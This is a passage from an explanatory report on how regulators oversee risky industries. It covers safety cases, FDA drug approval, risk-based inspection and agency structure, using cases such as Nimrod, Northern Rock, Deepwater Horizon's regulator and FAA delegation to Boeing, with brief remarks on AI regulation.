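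Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than comparable plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source instead of treating it afterwards. Carrigan and Harrington put the reduction in releases at 30%. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, cite an earlier presentation of the research, in which the difference from comparable plants was nearly 60,000 pounds.

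Carrigan and Harrington report that the difference between the two groups of plants had disappeared six years after the laws took effect. Managers may have quickly found the cheap improvements and then treated planning as paperwork. The National Academies describe a similar pattern in the research on management-based rules, and some people in the offshore industry call it "pencil-whipping", or filling in documents that have little to do with practice. The other plants may also have caught up, in which case the laws brought improvements forward without making them larger in the long run. Even then, the public would have benefited from several years of lower pollution.

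Bennear's study relies on a federal inventory to which plants report their own releases, and its totals in pounds count a mild chemical the same as a highly poisonous one. States that adopt such laws may also differ from other states in ways that affect pollution. Still, the study is better evidence than testimony from firms that found planning useful, because it compares plants under the requirement with similar plants that were not. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies should be used more but are not reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

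It is much harder to test whether safety cases prevent disasters, because fires and explosions on the scale of Piper Alpha are so rare that a country could go decades without one even under a bad regime.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The government appointed the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe, a danger that the design had contained for decades.

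The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and the ministry accepted the work as complete. QinetiQ, the company meant to give independent advice, endorsed it without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the deaths.

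He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case therefore looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed. He also criticised safety cases in general for being too long and obscure, for relying on outside consultants who did not know how crews used the equipment, and for being ignored once approved. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", to encourage writers to look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. He recommended shorter safety cases written by people who knew the aircraft, and did not propose abolishing them.

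The Nimrod's safety case did not need approval from an independent regulator, as offshore safety cases do. The Ministry of Defence needed the aircraft and also decided whether the argument for its safety was good enough. Offshore, HSE can refuse to accept a safety case, and it neither owns the platforms nor depends on their operation. A safety case is therefore much stronger when its reviewers have the expertise to find flaws and would not be harmed by reporting them.

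### How the FDA approves a medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence before a company can sell a new medicine. Congress introduced an earlier version of this requirement in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Under that law, a company could begin selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly held up thalidomide, a sedative, because its safety data were inadequate. Doctors elsewhere then discovered that it caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA's explicit approval for a new drug, and evidence that the drug worked as well as evidence that it was safe.

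The process usually has these steps:

1. **Laboratory and animal tests.** The company studies what the substance does in the body and what dose might be poisonous.
2. **Permission to test on people.** The company sends the FDA its results, its manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. It may begin after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.
3. **Phase 1.** Researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and detect common side effects.
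4. **Phase 2.** They test it on perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and which dose is best.
5. **Phase 3.** They compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in several hundred to a few thousand patients. They normally assign the treatments at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in other respects.
6. **Application and review.** The company submits all its evidence. FDA doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists examine it, often including the data on individual patients. They may inspect the factory and trial sites, and may consult a committee of outside experts.
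7. **Decision.** The FDA approves the drug for particular uses and agrees the wording of its label, or tells the company what is lacking.
8. **Monitoring after approval.** The company must report harmful effects. The FDA can require further studies, change the label or withdraw approval.

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Between phases, the FDA can discuss with a company what the next trial must show, so the company knows roughly what evidence it will need before it pays for the trial. Company fees fund part of the FDA's review work, and the FDA reviews drugs to deadlines.

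Coglianese and Lazer's comparison does not treat premarket approval as a separate category, but it resembles a performance standard that a firm must meet before it sells anything, so it also depends on measurement. The FDA can judge a heart drug without knowing how to invent one, but it must be able to define success, such as fewer heart attacks within two years, and test for it. It also needs the expertise to notice when a company has analysed its results misleadingly. Medicines suit this approach unusually well because researchers can compare treated and untreated patients, and each tablet on sale should be the same as those in the trial. Premarket approval is harder to apply to products that change after approval or that customers use in ways nobody tested, which matters for proposals to require approval of AI models.

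Even a large trial will miss some dangers. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 3,000 treated patients is

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26*

The trial would therefore miss the problem entirely about three times out of four. If ten million people then took the drug, about 1,000 would suffer liver failure. Trials may also be too short. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

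Patients also die when approval delays a good drug. These deaths attract less attention than deaths from a bad drug, because nobody can identify the patients whom the delayed drug would have saved. An agency that fears blame may therefore ask for more evidence than patients would want. The FDA sometimes accepts weaker evidence for drugs that treat serious diseases with few existing treatments, on condition that the company runs more trials after approval.

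### Combining requirements

Most regulators use several kinds of requirement in the same industry. American pipeline companies have to use electric current to protect pipes from corrosion, which is a prescriptive requirement. They must also keep the pressure below a limit calculated from a formula, but can choose the materials and thickness of the pipe, which makes the limit a performance standard. They have to write their own plans for preventing damage by diggers and ploughs, because the danger depends on what people do near each pipe. Meat producers similarly have to plan against contamination and meet limits on bacteria. Testing the meat would not be enough on its own, because tests cover only a few samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive.

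Combining methods can cover the weaknesses of each, but the regulator then needs more kinds of expertise and has more to check. A regulator that cannot check everything needs some way to choose where to look.

### Risk-based inspection

Risk-based regulation uses risk to set rules, direct inspections or both, and Britain has adopted it more widely than France or Germany. British workplace regulation does both. The law lets employers balance risk against cost, and the Health and Safety Executive sends inspectors where it expects the greatest danger. British food regulation uses risk to direct inspections but not to set the basic legal duty. Demeritt and colleagues point out that for almost 150 years businesses have had an absolute duty not to sell food that is injurious to health, although inspectors still visit the riskiest premises most often.

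In 2005 Philip Hampton's review for the British Treasury recommended this way of choosing inspections for all regulators, using food and workplace safety as models. Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, said it would replace "100% form-filling and 100% inspection". In *The Attractions of Risk-based Regulation*, Hutter (2005) places such reforms in a longer campaign to reduce the burden on business and make public bodies more like private companies. Scoring appealed to agencies under this pressure for reasons that did not depend on the scores being accurate: it seemed objective, came from business and helped agencies explain how they used their money.

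Regulators' basic method is to multiply the likelihood of harm by its severity. In an invented example, factory A has a 0.2 chance each year of an accident that does 10 units of harm, so its score is 2. Factory B has a 0.01 chance each year of an accident that does 500 units, so its score is 5. A regulator that can inspect only one would choose factory B.

The figure for A may be quite reliable. A site with a 0.2 yearly chance of an accident will have about four accidents in 20 years, so the regulator has something to count. Site B may never have had one, in which case its 0.01 is an engineer's judgement. If the true chance could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 0.05, the score for B could lie between 0.5 and 25. It might be a quarter of the score for A or more than 12 times as high, so the regulator does not know which site to visit. The ranking changes where the two scores are equal:

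*p × 500 = 2, so p = 0.004*

The regulator would therefore have to know whether B's chance of an accident is above or below one in 250 a year. Waiting for evidence would hardly help, because B would probably go 20 years without an accident whether its true annual chance were 0.001 or 0.01. The probability is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, in the first case and about 82% in the second. Such a record is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, but people easily mistake it for proof of safety, as they did with the Nimrod.

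Uncertainty can be a reason to inspect. A visit to site B might reveal whether its safety equipment works and so narrow the range, while a visit to A might only confirm what its accident record already shows. The regulator should also consider how much a visit would reduce the danger. Suppose an inspection would halve the danger at A, removing 1 unit of expected harm a year, but would reduce it by only a tenth at B, which is already well run, removing 0.5. A would then be the better choice, even though B has the higher score.

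### Northern Rock

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks and other financial firms until the government broke it up in 2013, was committed to risk-based regulation from the start. Hutter quotes its early plan to develop a single approach for all the firms, markets and sectors it regulated. The FSA scored each firm by how much damage its failure would do and how likely that failure was, then used the scores to decide how closely to supervise it.

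Northern Rock was a mortgage bank in north-east England. It had grown quickly by raising most of its money from investors in financial markets instead of from savers. In August 2007 those investors largely stopped lending because they no longer knew which institutions would lose money on American mortgages. The bank could not replace its funding and asked the Bank of England for emergency help. When this became public in September, customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a major British bank since the nineteenth century. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

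*The Supervision of Northern Rock: A Lessons Learned Review* (2008) is a report by the FSA's internal auditors on how the FSA supervised the bank. Supervisors had classed the bank as high impact and low probability. After a full assessment in early 2006, they scheduled the next for three years later, the longest interval available, and gave the bank no programme of problems to correct. They met its managers far less often than supervisors of comparable banks met theirs. The internal panel that reviewed such assessments did not have to see a detailed financial analysis. The auditors found that supervisors had paid too little attention to how the bank funded itself, and that the FSA's senior managers had not overseen the supervisors properly.

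The review mainly blamed how staff had applied the method, not the method itself. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, agreed that the supervision had been unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have saved the bank. His point is fair because the market freeze surprised almost everyone, including regulators who used other methods.

But the method probably contributed. Northern Rock's reliable profits and few loan defaults made failure look unlikely, but they had little to do with the danger that its funding would suddenly disappear. The low estimate led supervisors to look less closely, so they had fewer chances to discover that it was wrong. Scoring firms separately also made it easy to miss that several banks depended on the same markets and could run short of money at the same time.

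### Risks with low scores

The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin describe risk-based regulation as a means of "prioritizing attention to the highest risks" (quoted in van der Heijden, *Risk governance and risk-based regulation*, 2019). In *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010) and *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012), they argue that a regulator following this approach can neglect small risks that matter when added together.

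Suppose the regulator of sites A and B also oversees 2,000 small workshops, each with a 0.01 yearly chance of an accident that does 1 unit of harm. Each workshop scores only 0.01, so none will reach the top of a list of individual sites. Together they score 20, nearly three times the combined score of A and B. A regulator that ranks problems instead of individual sites might notice that all the workshops use the same faulty heater and ask the manufacturer to recall it.

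A low score can also become wrong when a firm changes owners, cuts its maintenance budget or starts using a new process, and a regulator that never visits will not find out. Firms that learn they are unlikely to be inspected may take less care. Black and Baldwin also warn that regulators tend to concentrate on familiar risks, because their scoring systems were built to record those. HSE's general inspectors long overlooked workplace radon, which had several of these features.

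Defenders of risk-based regulation reply that every regulator sets priorities, openly or not. Suppose an agency has 100,000 premises to cover and 50 inspectors who can each make 100 visits a year. It can visit only 5% of the premises annually. If it does not choose them by risk, it will choose by some other method, such as complaints, habit or newspaper headlines. These methods also leave risks out, and outsiders have more difficulty seeing which ones. With a published scoring system, critics can at least point to a mistaken estimate and ask the agency to correct it.

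This reply justifies setting priorities, but not ignoring everything with a low score. Black and Baldwin recommend cheaper ways to watch low-scored firms, such as occasional random visits, campaigns on a single problem and questionnaires that firms complete themselves. Random visits also test the scores. If the agency made 400 of its 5,000 visits to randomly chosen low-scored premises and found serious breaches at 20 of them, it could estimate that about 5% of all low-scored premises had serious breaches, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. If it had expected 1%, it would know that its scoring was wrong without waiting for an accident to show it.

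## Should one agency regulate a technology, or several?

When legislators set up a regulator, they decide how many agencies will share the work and which jobs to keep apart, such as promoting an industry and policing it. These are separate decisions, though people often argue about them as if they were one. A country can give one agency all its safety regulation and still put promotion and accident investigation elsewhere.

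### Concentrated and spread authority

Authority in the United States is often divided among several agencies. The average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) uses the term "shared regulatory space" for areas where agencies have overlapping or connected powers. One of its examples is food safety, which involves fifteen federal agencies. The FDA sets standards for most food, the Department of Agriculture covers meat, poultry and processed eggs, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pesticide residues. In 2008 congressional auditors found that this division led to inconsistent oversight and inefficient use of resources.

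A single agency has several advantages. Few people understand a new technology, and one agency can bring them together, whereas five might each hire one or two. Companies have one set of rules to follow, and the public knows whom to blame if something goes wrong. A single agency is also less likely to leave gaps. Before the 2008 financial crisis, five federal agencies supervised different parts of American finance, but some firms fell outside all of them and nobody was responsible for the system as a whole.

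One argument for having several agencies is that each can know a particular industry well. An official who has regulated hospitals for years knows how doctors use a device, while a specialist in the device may not. A second agency may also notice what the first has missed. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore drilling regulator that fails to enforce its safety standards, while a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig finds the problem. An industry that wants to capture its regulators also has to lobby more of them.

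The benefit of adding a second agency depends on how the two affect each other. Suppose a single agency misses 20% of serious faults. If a second agency is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, only 4% will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if each becomes less careful because it expects the other to find the faults, and so misses half of them, 25% will get past both (0.5 × 0.5), which is worse than one agency working alone. The benefit also shrinks if the two use the same data or trust the same experts, because they will then tend to miss the same faults.

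The argument that several agencies are harder to capture than one similarly holds only if any one of them can act alone. If all of them must agree before a rule takes effect, an industry that wants to stop the rule needs to win over only one.

Legislators don't always spread authority across agencies for good reasons. Freeman and Rossi suggest that congressional committees try to win powers for the agencies they oversee, that politicians with different aims compromise by giving each side's preferred agency a share, and that some overlaps are accidents of laws passed decades apart. The result may be an arrangement that nobody would vote for as a whole. It is hard to undo because the agencies, their committees and the groups they serve all defend it.

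Merging agencies may also just move their disputes inside the new agency. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined more than forty agencies and offices into the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over drug trafficking and immigration continued, and in 2009 congressional auditors warned that the arrangements for drug cases could duplicate investigations and endanger officers. In a reply to Freeman and Rossi, Biber (2012) treats the balance between combining decisions and dividing them as a permanent problem of government.

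### How agencies coordinate

*Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) points out that overlap and coordination are also separate choices. Two agencies may have the same powers without ever consulting each other, or different powers and a duty to consult.

Freeman and Rossi rank consultation requirements by how much they restrict the deciding agency. At the weak end, the EPA "may consult" other agencies before it registers a pesticide. When it makes general rules on pesticides, it must ask two other departments for comments and publish a response to any that arrive on time. The agency that licenses hydroelectric dams must adopt other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with its legal duties. At the strong end, one agency cannot act without another's consent.

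Strong duties protect against more mistakes but also stop more good projects. If five agencies must each approve a project, and each independently approves 90% of the projects that deserve approval, all five will approve only about 59% of them (0.9⁵).

One remedy is to appoint a lead agency. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by delays in approving power lines across federal land, told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. The following year the department and eight other agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on who would do what, but it had little effect, and companies still had to go to one agency after another. In 2009, after months of negotiation, nine agencies signed a new agreement to review each project together, with deadlines and a single set of documents. They also changed the lead agency, which on federal land was now usually the department that managed the land,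 since it had to give permission anyway.

These memoranda are popular because agencies can sign them without new legislation. They can work well when all they do is divide up work. Under a 1954 agreement, for example, normally only one of the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission takes action over a prescription drug advertisement. But courts generally cannot enforce these agreements, and agencies may neglect them for years. Freeman and Rossi conclude that a central coordinator may be necessary when agencies are reluctant to cooperate.

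In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to coordinate financial regulators. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of eight regulators and an insurance expert also vote. It can place a financial firm that isn't a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, if the firm's failure could threaten the whole financial system. In 2013 and 2014 it did this to the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. MetLife persuaded a judge to overturn the council's decision about it in 2016. The council released GE Capital after the firm sold most of its business. This was arguably a success, since the firm had become less dangerous. By the end of 2018 the council had also released AIG and Prudential.

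The council has had some influence over its own members. In 2012 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission could not win enough commissioners' votes for stricter rules on money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council published its own proposals that November, and the commission adopted reforms in 2014. A regulator can reject the council's formal recommendations but has to explain why in writing. The council's weakness is that most of its members run the agencies it might have to criticise.

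Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has no such powers. The regulators for competition, data protection and communications set it up voluntarily in 2020, and the financial conduct regulator joined the next year. Their duties can conflict. For instance, the communications regulator wants websites to check users' ages to protect children, while the data protection regulator wants them to collect as little personal information as possible. The two have published joint statements on how companies can satisfy both. In 2024 the forum began a trial service that gave companies a single informal answer to questions involving more than one regulator.

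This probably helps when officials or companies don't know each other's rules. If two regulators understand each other and still disagree, the forum cannot decide between them. A House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 that Parliament put the forum on a statutory footing and give its members duties to cooperate.

### Promotion and regulation: the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the jobs of both promoting it and regulating its safety. Most American reactor experts then worked for the AEC or its contractors. In 1961 the AEC put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same commissioners still controlled both promotion and regulation. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the AEC's own laboratories questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as well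 as the AEC said. Critics concluded that an agency committed to nuclear power could not judge its dangers fairly.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in January 1975, and most of the AEC's other work to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress was responding partly to the conflict of interest, but after the oil embargo of 1973 politicians also wanted one body to manage research on all kinds of energy.

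In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing new plants and retained some of the AEC's promotional attitude. In 1977 a valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and the operators there made much the same mistake as the Three Mile Island operators did two years later, though without serious damage. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC made sure that operators at other plants learned from it.

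In 1974, Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC had no legal duty to promote nuclear power, but it took over the AEC's regulatory staff and many of their working methods. It arguably changed more after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when it demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. Regulation and promotion remain separate, although in 2024 Congress told the NRC to amend its mission statement so that regulation does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy.

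### The Minerals Management Service

The US Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to improve the collection of the government's share of oil and gas revenue. Scientists at the US Geological Survey had previously done this work and lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to an independent panel. The MMS also leased areas of the seabed to oil companies and regulated the safety of their drilling. Two agencies had previously divided those jobs between them and often fought over jurisdiction. Carrigan reports in *Reform in Real Time* that hardly anyone objected to combining the three jobs, and that most commentators who had doubts wanted to merge even more.

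On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to be split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The reasoning was that an agency that earned money from drilling would be reluctant to restrain it.

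The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, largely agreed. It found that political demand for revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often pushed MMS to favour development over safety. MMS also lacked technical expertise, and its budget for offshore work had stayed flat or fallen over twenty years while deepwater production boomed.

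Carrigan doubts that combining the jobs was to blame. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff near the Gulf, and the two groups cooperated so little that revenue collection suffered. In a notorious scandal, agency employees accepted gifts from oil companies and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But Carrigan argued in a talk, reported in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), that this misconduct happened largely in the revenue unit. Carrigan instead stresses what politicians and the public wanted. From 1996 to 2009, MMS staff testified at 41 non-budget congressional hearings. Only one dealt substantially with regulation, and it was mainly about drilling on land.

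Some of the National Commission's own evidence supports this view. MMS had tried to make companies report more data on accidents. It gave up after the White House budget office agreed with the industry that the rule would cost too much. Splitting MMS would not have prevented that decision, because the budget office was not part of MMS.

The split also changed less than it appeared to. The revenue unit became a separate office within months because it had always worked separately. Separating leasing from safety took until October 2011, and officials identified 49 points at which the two new bureaus would still depend on each other. Congressional auditors found in 2012 that the bureaus shared a computer system and a New Orleans office. One official told them that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a problem.

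The National Commission had wanted a stronger separation. Its two chairs objected that the new divisions still reported to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission proposed an independent safety agency within the department, funded by industry fees and led by a director appointed by the president for a term of five or six years. The new safety bureau got its own director and budget, but less independence than the commission had proposed.

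On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior merged the leasing and safety bureaus again, as the Marine Minerals Administration. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves revenue collection separate and keeps the safety rules adopted since 2010. The order cites duplicated management and computer systems as reasons for the merger, and attributes the disaster mainly to companies' operational failures rather than to how MMS was organised. Those failures were the immediate cause, but a better regulator might still have caught them.

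An energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026) called the merger a long-discussed attempt to improve efficiency, not a response to pressure from the oil industry. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the regulators after the 2010 disaster have warned of trouble for safety oversight. Senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to examine the plan, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

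If Carrigan is right that the split changed little, the merger may not change much either, since the staff already shared buildings. The main loss is probably a separate safety director who could argue for the safety budget and disagree openly with the officials who lease out the seabed.

### The Financial Services Authority

Britain tried concentrating financial regulation in one agency, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). By the end of 2001 it had taken over the work of nine earlier regulators. It checked whether banks and insurers were financially sound and whether firms treated their customers fairly. The Bank of England kept a general responsibility for financial stability, and the Treasury controlled public money.

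After the failure of Northern Rock and the far larger bank rescues of 2008, critics found two defects in this arrangement: work on the treatment of customers had taken attention away from whether banks could survive, and nobody was clearly responsible for dangers that built up across the whole system. The Bank of England could warn about those dangers but had few powers to act, while the FSA had powers over firms but concentrated on them one at a time.

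The government announced in June 2010 that it would abolish the FSA, and did so in April 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, now supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and how markets operate. A new committee at the Bank monitors the financial system as a whole. The reform split one agency in two but also brought bank supervision closer to the central bank. The two regulators have a legal duty to coordinate, and the PRA can stop the FCA from taking action that would threaten financial stability.

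No large British bank has needed a public rescue since Britain abolished the FSA. When the American parent of Silicon Valley Bank UK failed in March 2023, the Bank of England arranged the subsidiary's sale to HSBC for £1 over a weekend. But banks also hold much more capital than they did in 2007, under international standards that Britain would probably have adopted even if it had kept the FSA.

A specialised agency can still leave gaps at the edge of its legal powers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) failed seriously in its own specialty with London Capital & Finance, which collapsed in January 2019 after selling about £237 million of risky bonds to some 11,600 people. An inquiry led by the retired judge Elizabeth Gloster found that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. The FCA had authorised the firm, but its staff paid too little attention to the bond business because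 selling the bonds was not itself a regulated activity.

### Accident investigation

A regulator that approved an aircraft has a reason to blame the pilot when the aircraft crashes. The United States therefore has a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigate civil aviation accidents, along with major accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress created the board in 1967 within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the FAA. In 1974 Congress decided that an investigator could not do its job properly inside a department whose own decisions might be at fault, and the board became fully independent the next year.

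The NTSB can examine wreckage, demand documents and testimony, hold public hearings and publish its findings. It states the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. But it cannot make rules, ground aircraft, fine anyone or decide who must pay compensation, and lawyers cannot use its official conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. These limits make companies and pilots somewhat more willing to cooperate. The NTSB also relies on technical help from manufacturers, airlines and the FAA, which know the equipment best but may have something to hide.

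The transport secretary has to reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days but can reject them. The FAA can also take many years to act. In 1996 a Boeing 747 exploded off New York when vapour ignited in a nearly empty fuel tank, and that December the NTSB recommended ways to make such vapour less flammable. The FAA did not require such measures until 2008.

The NTSB's influence comes mainly from publicity. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board analysed records of flights near the airport. It found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA already had data showing the danger but had not acted on it. An investigator inside the FAA might have found the same pattern, but their superiors would have had good reason not to publicise it.

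Although the National Commission favoured separating functions, it wanted its proposed offshore safety agency to investigate all accidents itself. The agency would have had the right engineers, but it would sometimes have had to decide whether its own inspectors were at fault.

### What reorganisation costs and what it can prove

Reorganising an agency takes longer than the public stays interested. According to Carrigan, the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* published 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but coverage had fallen most of the way back by August. In a Gallup poll before the spill, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who put the environment first by 15 percentage points. The environment led in May, but by the following March growth was ahead again, by 18 points. The safety bureau opened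 seven months after that. A government that spends the months after a disaster on a new structure may therefore have little political support left for stricter rules or a larger budget.

A disaster can also displace reforms already under way. A bill introduced in Congress in 2009 would have merged MMS with the Bureau of Land Management's onshore oil and gas programme to improve revenue collection. The version the House of Representatives passed in July 2010 instead split MMS into three. According to Carrigan, a reform that changes little in practice at least does not commit the government to a policy that voters may soon stop wanting.

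The direct cost of the split is hard to isolate, because the extra $91 million the Obama administration requested for offshore oversight after the spill was meant to pay for both the split and better safety work. If oversight improved, the extra money may have contributed more than the new structure. New rules may also have helped. MMS had tried for years to make companies adopt formal safety management systems, but the industry resisted, and the systems became compulsory only after the disaster.

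As with safety cases, the rarity of disasters makes the effect even harder to measure. If a spill as large as Deepwater Horizon had a one in 40 chance each year, and splitting MMS did nothing to reduce it, the chance of going 15 years without one would still be about 68%. So the lack of another such spill before the 2026 merger is only weak evidence that the split worked. Governments also tend to reorganise an agency just after its worst failure, so the following years would probably look better whatever they did.

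Comparing many agencies may not show whether having several jobs makes a regulator more likely to fail, because agencies with several jobs may have been given harder problems. In a book on the financial crisis, the Gulf spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, Carrigan (2017) uses statistics and case studies to challenge the view that competing missions caused regulators to fail.

It is easier to show that a reorganisation changed who can make a decision or publish a finding. The NTSB can criticise the FAA without the FAA's permission, and the Prudential Regulation Authority can block an action by the FCA. The 1974 nuclear reform removed the regulator's legal duty to promote the industry. By this standard, the break-up of MMS was a modest reform. It gave the safety bureau its own director and budget, but left both bureaus under the same department and the same political pressure to produce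 oil.

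## How much can be left to companies and private bodies?

Regulators hand much of their work to people outside government. Companies know their own products better than officials do and can pay salaries that governments cannot. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Private bodies can also change their rules faster than a public agency, which must follow set procedures.

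A regulator can authorise a company's employees to check the company's products on its behalf. It can require the company to hire an outside auditor. Or it can let a private body, called a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), write and enforce most of the rules for its own industry, usually under a government supervisor. In all three cases, the people checking may depend on the companies they check, so it matters a lot who chooses them, who pays them and who reviews their work.

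### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than fifty years, and aviation regulators in other countries also delegate it. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, many of whom worked for manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One former Boeing engineer told the *Seattle Times* that under this system "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if the engineers did not decide as the FAA would.

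In 2005 the FAA created a programme that authorises whole companies rather than individuals. Boeing now chose and managed its own representatives, about 1,500 in all, and they dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. The FAA hoped to spend less time on routine questions and more on features that were new or critical to safety.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the FAA delegated certification work on the MAX to Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA had originally kept the review of safety documents on MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, but had delegated that review by then.

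The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 Boeing representatives. Only six of the engineers were senior. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned an international team of regulators, which concluded that the agency could not independently assess Boeing's work on MCAS. If the FAA's specialists had known the details, they would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the aircraft's other flight controls.

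Boeing's representatives did not fill this gap. In 2013 one of them approved Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and more pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing, but not with the FAA, about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation of MCAS, both of which contributed to the crashes. Boeing also did not disclose a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The rules did not require Boeing to report the test.

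In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the arrangement creates inherent conflicts of interest, because Boeing pays and supervises the people who are supposed to represent the FAA.

One party's staff wrote the report, but its most damaging figures come from the transport department's inspector general, who counted the delegated tasks, and the international team, which counted the FAA's staff. Whether delegation itself was to blame is less clear. FAA managers also overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787, and keeping more work inside the agency would not have prevented that. American airlines had only one passenger death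 from 2010 to 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily. A committee that the transport secretary appointed after the crashes supported keeping delegation and recommended improvements.

The safety record is good evidence that companies can check familiar technology, but much weaker evidence that they can check something like MCAS, which was new and which the FAA's engineers did not fully understand. The FAA's original plan to delegate routine work and review novel features itself was sensible, but the agency failed to stick to it.

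Congress tried to correct this in 2020. The FAA must now approve each Boeing representative, and company managers who interfere with a representative's work face penalties. The FAA says that when it reviewed the MAX 7, it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, however, and renewed the company's authority for three years from June 2025. It also returned the final approval of individual aircraft to Boeing in stages. The two did this work on alternating weeks from September 2025, and Boeing took over the rest in July 2026 (FAA 2026). Airways points out that this gave Boeing no new power over the designs. The FAA argued in 2025 that delegation would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. This is a good reason to delegate if the inspectors do spend the time that way, because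 some defects are easier to see during assembly than in a finished aircraft.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

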